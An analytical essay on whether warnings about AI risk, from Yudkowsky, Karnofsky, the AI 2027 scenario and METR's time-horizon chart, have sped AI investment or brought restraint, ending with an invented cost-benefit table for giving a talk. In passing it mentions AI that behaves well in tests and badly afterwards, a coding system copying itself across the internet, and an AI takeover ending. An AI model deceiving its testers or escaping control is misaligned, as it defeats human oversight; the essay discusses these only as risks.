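*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) treats AGI as a fiction that venture capital speculation both drives and profits from, and argues that a fiction is easier to mobilise than facts. That could explain why a vague warning about AGI is so useful to a company that is raising money, but the paper doesn't measure any investor's response. A warning and an advertisement could well contain the same claim about a product while only the advertisement reaches anyone with money to invest.

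### Altman on Yudkowsky

The best-known claim that a warning helped build the AI industry comes from OpenAI's Sam Altman. On 3 February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, is probably the most prominent person to argue that advanced AI will kill everyone. In the same message, reproduced in Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023), Altman credited him with interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

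Altman knew first-hand why he had helped found OpenAI, but he also had a motive to tease Yudkowsky, who was accusing companies like his of endangering the world. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, supports part of Altman's claim, reporting that Yudkowsky influenced the venture capitalist Peter Thiel's early AI investments, inspired one of DeepMind's founders and helped connect the company with Thiel.

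However, Hagey also says that Yudkowsky at first wanted to hasten "the singularity", a hoped-for explosion of machine intelligence, so some of his influence may have come from enthusiasm rather than warnings. Introducing a founder to a rich investor is also a much more direct way to raise money than publishing a post for programmers.

If Altman is right, the effect was large because AGI was obscure. Few investors would consider funding DeepMind, and Yudkowsky knew one who would, Peter Thiel. By 2022, code generation already had backers with far more money than Thiel, so another warning could have added much less.

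Yudkowsky's defenders could reply that OpenAI and DeepMind are more careful than whoever would have led the field without them. That may be true, but they would be arguing from the competition frame, excusing a faster race because better people are winning it.

### Warnings that bring restraint

Warnings can also make people more careful. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a post written after Microsoft's Bing chatbot had alarmed its users, describes two sceptics who changed their minds. Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, still doubted that they were intelligent but had become more worried about them, partly because OpenAI and Microsoft had released products so fast that Google felt pressed to hurry too. Russ Roberts, who presents the economics podcast EconTalk, seemed largely won over after interviewing someone who explained the risks gently. The post's author acknowledges that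 this was not a systematic review. Two cases are too few to generalise from, and neither man decides what an AI company spends.

The post also warns that the public may divide into camps, as Americans did over climate change, when many became more sceptical while the evidence grew stronger. Its author found lay people easy to convince and machine learning experts very hard. That is discouraging for Not Relevant, who most wanted to convince programmers. A friend who had worked at DeepMind thought the danger was real but about thirty years away, and not worth discussing yet.

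Karnofsky thinks the content of a warning matters a great deal. People who hear only that AI is dangerous will infer that it is powerful and important, but hearing that a misaligned AI could harm whoever builds it gives them a reason not to build it first. He therefore wants speakers to explain how an AI could come to have dangerous goals, and why it might behave well in tests and badly afterwards.

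Not Relevant's example is fairly good by this standard. A coding system that copies itself across the internet is a problem for its own makers, and programmers can follow each step. But the example is just as specific about what the system can do, and a listener who remembers only that AI will soon write entire programs has heard a reason to invest in it.

Detailed warnings have drawbacks too. One commenter under Karnofsky's post thought that nuance would slow the spread of the message, and preferred to say simply that AI could be powerful, that building it too quickly could be dangerous, and that safety research needs more money. Another, Ardenlk, warned that people who hear about one particular mechanism may fix it and think they have solved the whole problem. AprilSR had raised much the same worry about code generation under Not Relevant's post.

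Karnofsky accepts that warnings may speed up AI but argues that they are worth it. In a footnote, he imagines a world where nobody had tried to raise awareness. He says that world might have more time before dangerous AI arrives, but almost nobody would be working on the risks, and he thinks that would be worse on balance. Unlike the argument in Not Relevant, his does not depend on the investment having been inevitable.

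He also took precautions with his own essays. He called the series "The Most Important Century", partly because a century is too long to excite the people he least wanted to attract. He discussed misaligned AI before he discussed how soon AI might arrive, and he accepted invitations to podcasts but didn't ask for them. A company advertising a coding tool would choose a title that excited people, discuss how soon the technology would arrive before its risks, and seek out interviews.

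### A scenario that reached the White House

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about the arrival of superhuman AI. Kokotajlo had commented on Not Relevant's post three years earlier, and had since worked at OpenAI and left over safety concerns. Coding agents are the story's turning point, and AI takes over in one of its two endings. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a blogger who helped with the writing and publicity, explains that the team expected AI agents to improve gradually in 2025 and 2026, and coding agents to become good enough to make a substantial difference in 2027.

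The scenario found a large audience. Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for the New York Times in May 2025 (Douthat, 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). He later interviewed the American vice-president, JD Vance, who said he had read the scenario. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well, and Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI.

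In *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a debate posted on LessWrong, SE Gyges argues that most readers took the scenario as a story about competition with China. The plot is an arms race in which only the American AI has a chance of being safe, so readers learn that it matters who builds it first. Gyges also reads the scenario as a version of OpenAI's business plan, since in one ending the government makes the leading company's American rivals sell it most of their computers. Kokotajlo and his colleagues, who wrote the scenario, had said in a footnote that they were making a prediction and hoped it wouldn't come true.

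Another participant in the debate thought Gyges was being unfair to Vance. American officials had wanted to beat China at every new technology for more than a decade, so it was an achievement to have a vice-president treat a pause as worth considering at all.

The dates support this reply. According to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*, one of President Trump's first acts on returning to office was an order to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and in February 2025 Vance told a summit in Paris that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard". Both came before *AI 2027*. Vance already saw AI as a competition, and the scenario may have made him a little more cautious or only given him a more vivid reason to race. His answer to Douthat is consistent with either and doesn't mention spending. There is good evidence that *AI 2027* reached someone with power over AI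 policy, but none that it raised or lowered a budget.

### A chart that investors use

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, publishes a chart of their time horizons. A model with a time horizon of one hour completes half of the tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. Most of the tasks involve software, so the chart mostly shows progress in code generation. METR studies these abilities because they could become dangerous, but the chart itself contains no argument for caution.

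Investors widely use METR's time-horizon chart to argue for buying into AI, according to a published summary of *Understanding the Most Viral Chart in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an episode of the finance podcast Odd Lots on which two METR staff appeared. The time horizon had been doubling about every seven months, but more recently it doubled about every four. It reached about 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

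Such a chart could bring investment forward. An investor might think a coding system will be worth buying into when it can do a month's work, or about 160 hours. Getting there from 12 hours takes 3.7 doublings, which is about 26 months at the old pace and 15 at the new one. An investor who accepts the new pace should expect the product 11 months sooner, and may invest sooner too. Unlike the Wall Street Journal's list of funds, the chart gives investors information they could not easily have worked out for themselves, so its effect would come from that information as well as from attention.

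The METR staff on the podcast were more careful than the investors. They pointed out that the chart covers only software and machine-learning tasks, and that the tasks a model can complete 80 per cent of the time are about a quarter as long as the chart's headline figure. For Claude Opus 4.6, that would be about three hours. An investor who needs a model to do a month's work with that reliability would have to wait nearly two years, even at the faster pace.

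METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) stresses how uncertain the figures are. METR had increased its set of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Before this change, the upper limit of its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central figure, and afterwards it was still 2.3 times. METR calls the remaining ranges "very wide". Much like the second half of Karnofsky's warning, a caveat of this kind is harder to remember than a steeply rising line.

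METR's chart has the clearest reported use by investors of all the warnings and safety research discussed here. But the report is second-hand and names no fund that bought more because of the chart. An investor who already owns AI shares might show the chart to clients to justify a decision made for other reasons, such as Claude Code's revenue.

Investors wrote some of the prominent essays about coding agents in early 2026. In January, the venture firm Sequoia Capital published *2026*, which declares "AGI is here, now" and gives coding agents as the first example. Sequoia was encouraging founders to be more ambitious, and it admits that investors have no authority to define AGI. The essay shows that a large investor saw coding agents as a reason for optimism. It doesn't show that warnings contributed, since Sequoia could see the products and their sales.

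### Pauses and fundraising in 2026

In 2026 some AI companies did hold back. Employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July. In August, according to Axios, OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and Anthropic announced it had paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks. Both had recently had security incidents involving their own AI agents.

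It is hard to say how much the warnings helped persuade the companies to stop. The incidents alone gave them an urgent reason. But a manager who had read years of warnings might have understood the incidents more quickly, and employees who had signed a letter would have been harder to ignore. One way to separate these influences would be to compare companies that had similar incidents but very different numbers of worried employees.

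The pauses were also small. Christiano thought that releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI one to four weeks closer, so a two-week halt by the whole industry might cancel an effect of about that size. But OpenAI stopped only some of its training, and its competitors could carry on. If warnings caused this pause but had earlier helped create OpenAI, as Altman claims, they would still have accelerated AI overall.

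Investors did not seem deterred. On 28 September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved a new model after internal safety tests. The next day it relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March.

The one-day gap doesn't support the cynical view that a model too dangerous to release is the best advertisement an AI company could have, because OpenAI had very probably settled on roughly this valuation before the news about the shelved model came out. OpenAI was also only seeking the money, and a seller can ask for any price. The cynical view would be more plausible if investors had then offered more while OpenAI's revenue stayed the same, whereas a lower offer might have meant that the safety news deterred them.

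Musk's behaviour is more telling. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a halt to AI development, according to New Lines Magazine. Three years later his company agreed to pay $60 billion for Cursor because Grok had fallen behind in coding. Whatever he believed about the danger, it didn't stop him from competing. He is one unusually competitive man, but he controls more money than nearly anyone a warning might persuade to be careful.

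### Whether to give the talk

Suppose someone is deciding whether to give a talk that uses code generation to explain AI risk. They need to estimate how many listeners the talk will persuade to work for caution, counting only those whom nobody else would have persuaded, and how much investment it will bring forward. To compare the two, they also need to judge how much early investment one persuaded listener makes up for. Suppose they think one listener does enough good to make up for $1 million of investment arriving a year early. All the figures in the table are invented.

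| Talk | Listeners persuaded | Investment brought forward by a year | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers, good talk | 20 | $1m | $19m in favour |
| Programmers, poor talk | 2 | $1m | $1m in favour |
| Officials, high estimate of investment | 20 | $100m | $80m against |
| Officials, high estimate, twice as persuasive | 40 | $100m | $60m against |
| Officials, low estimate of investment | 20 | $10m | $10m in favour |

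A talk to programmers is worth giving even if it persuades only a tenth as many people as expected. If the high estimate of investment is right, a talk to officials isn't worth giving even if it persuades twice as many people as expected, but it is worth giving if the low estimate is right. The speaker can learn something about persuasion by asking the audience a few months later, but has no similar way to find out about the investment. It could be nothing or billions, so the decision usually depends on that estimate.

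The result also depends on how harmful the attracted money is. Habryka thought that money attracted by ChatGPT was three to five times as harmful as other AI money. If money attracted by the talk were equally harmful, one persuaded listener would offset only $200,000 to $333,000 of it. The good talk to programmers would still be worth giving, but the poor one would not.

Talking about code generation brings little investment forward if investors would have heard about it anyway, but it also persuades few extra people if its listeners would have learned of the risks without it. Peter Slattery wrote in a January 2023 comment on Karnofsky's post that everyone he knew on LinkedIn was already reading about ChatGPT, so a post from him was unlikely to lead anyone to speed up AI. But he had never seen a post there that explained the more serious risks. That was a good argument for speaking at the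 time, at least to his own contacts. It is weaker now that a vice-president has been asked in the New York Times about a pause, because fewer people depend on any one speaker to hear about the risks.

The table's figure for officials is an average of very uneven outcomes. Most talks to officials will lead to no spending, but one might help to start a national programme, as fear of Japan did in the 1980s. If a talk has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $10 billion programme to begin a year early, the expected amount is $100 million, which is the high estimate. A 1 in 1,000 chance gives the low estimate of $10 million. With 20 listeners persuaded, the talk breaks even at a 1 in 500 chance, but nobody has followed up enough talks to officials to know whether the true chance is higher or lower.
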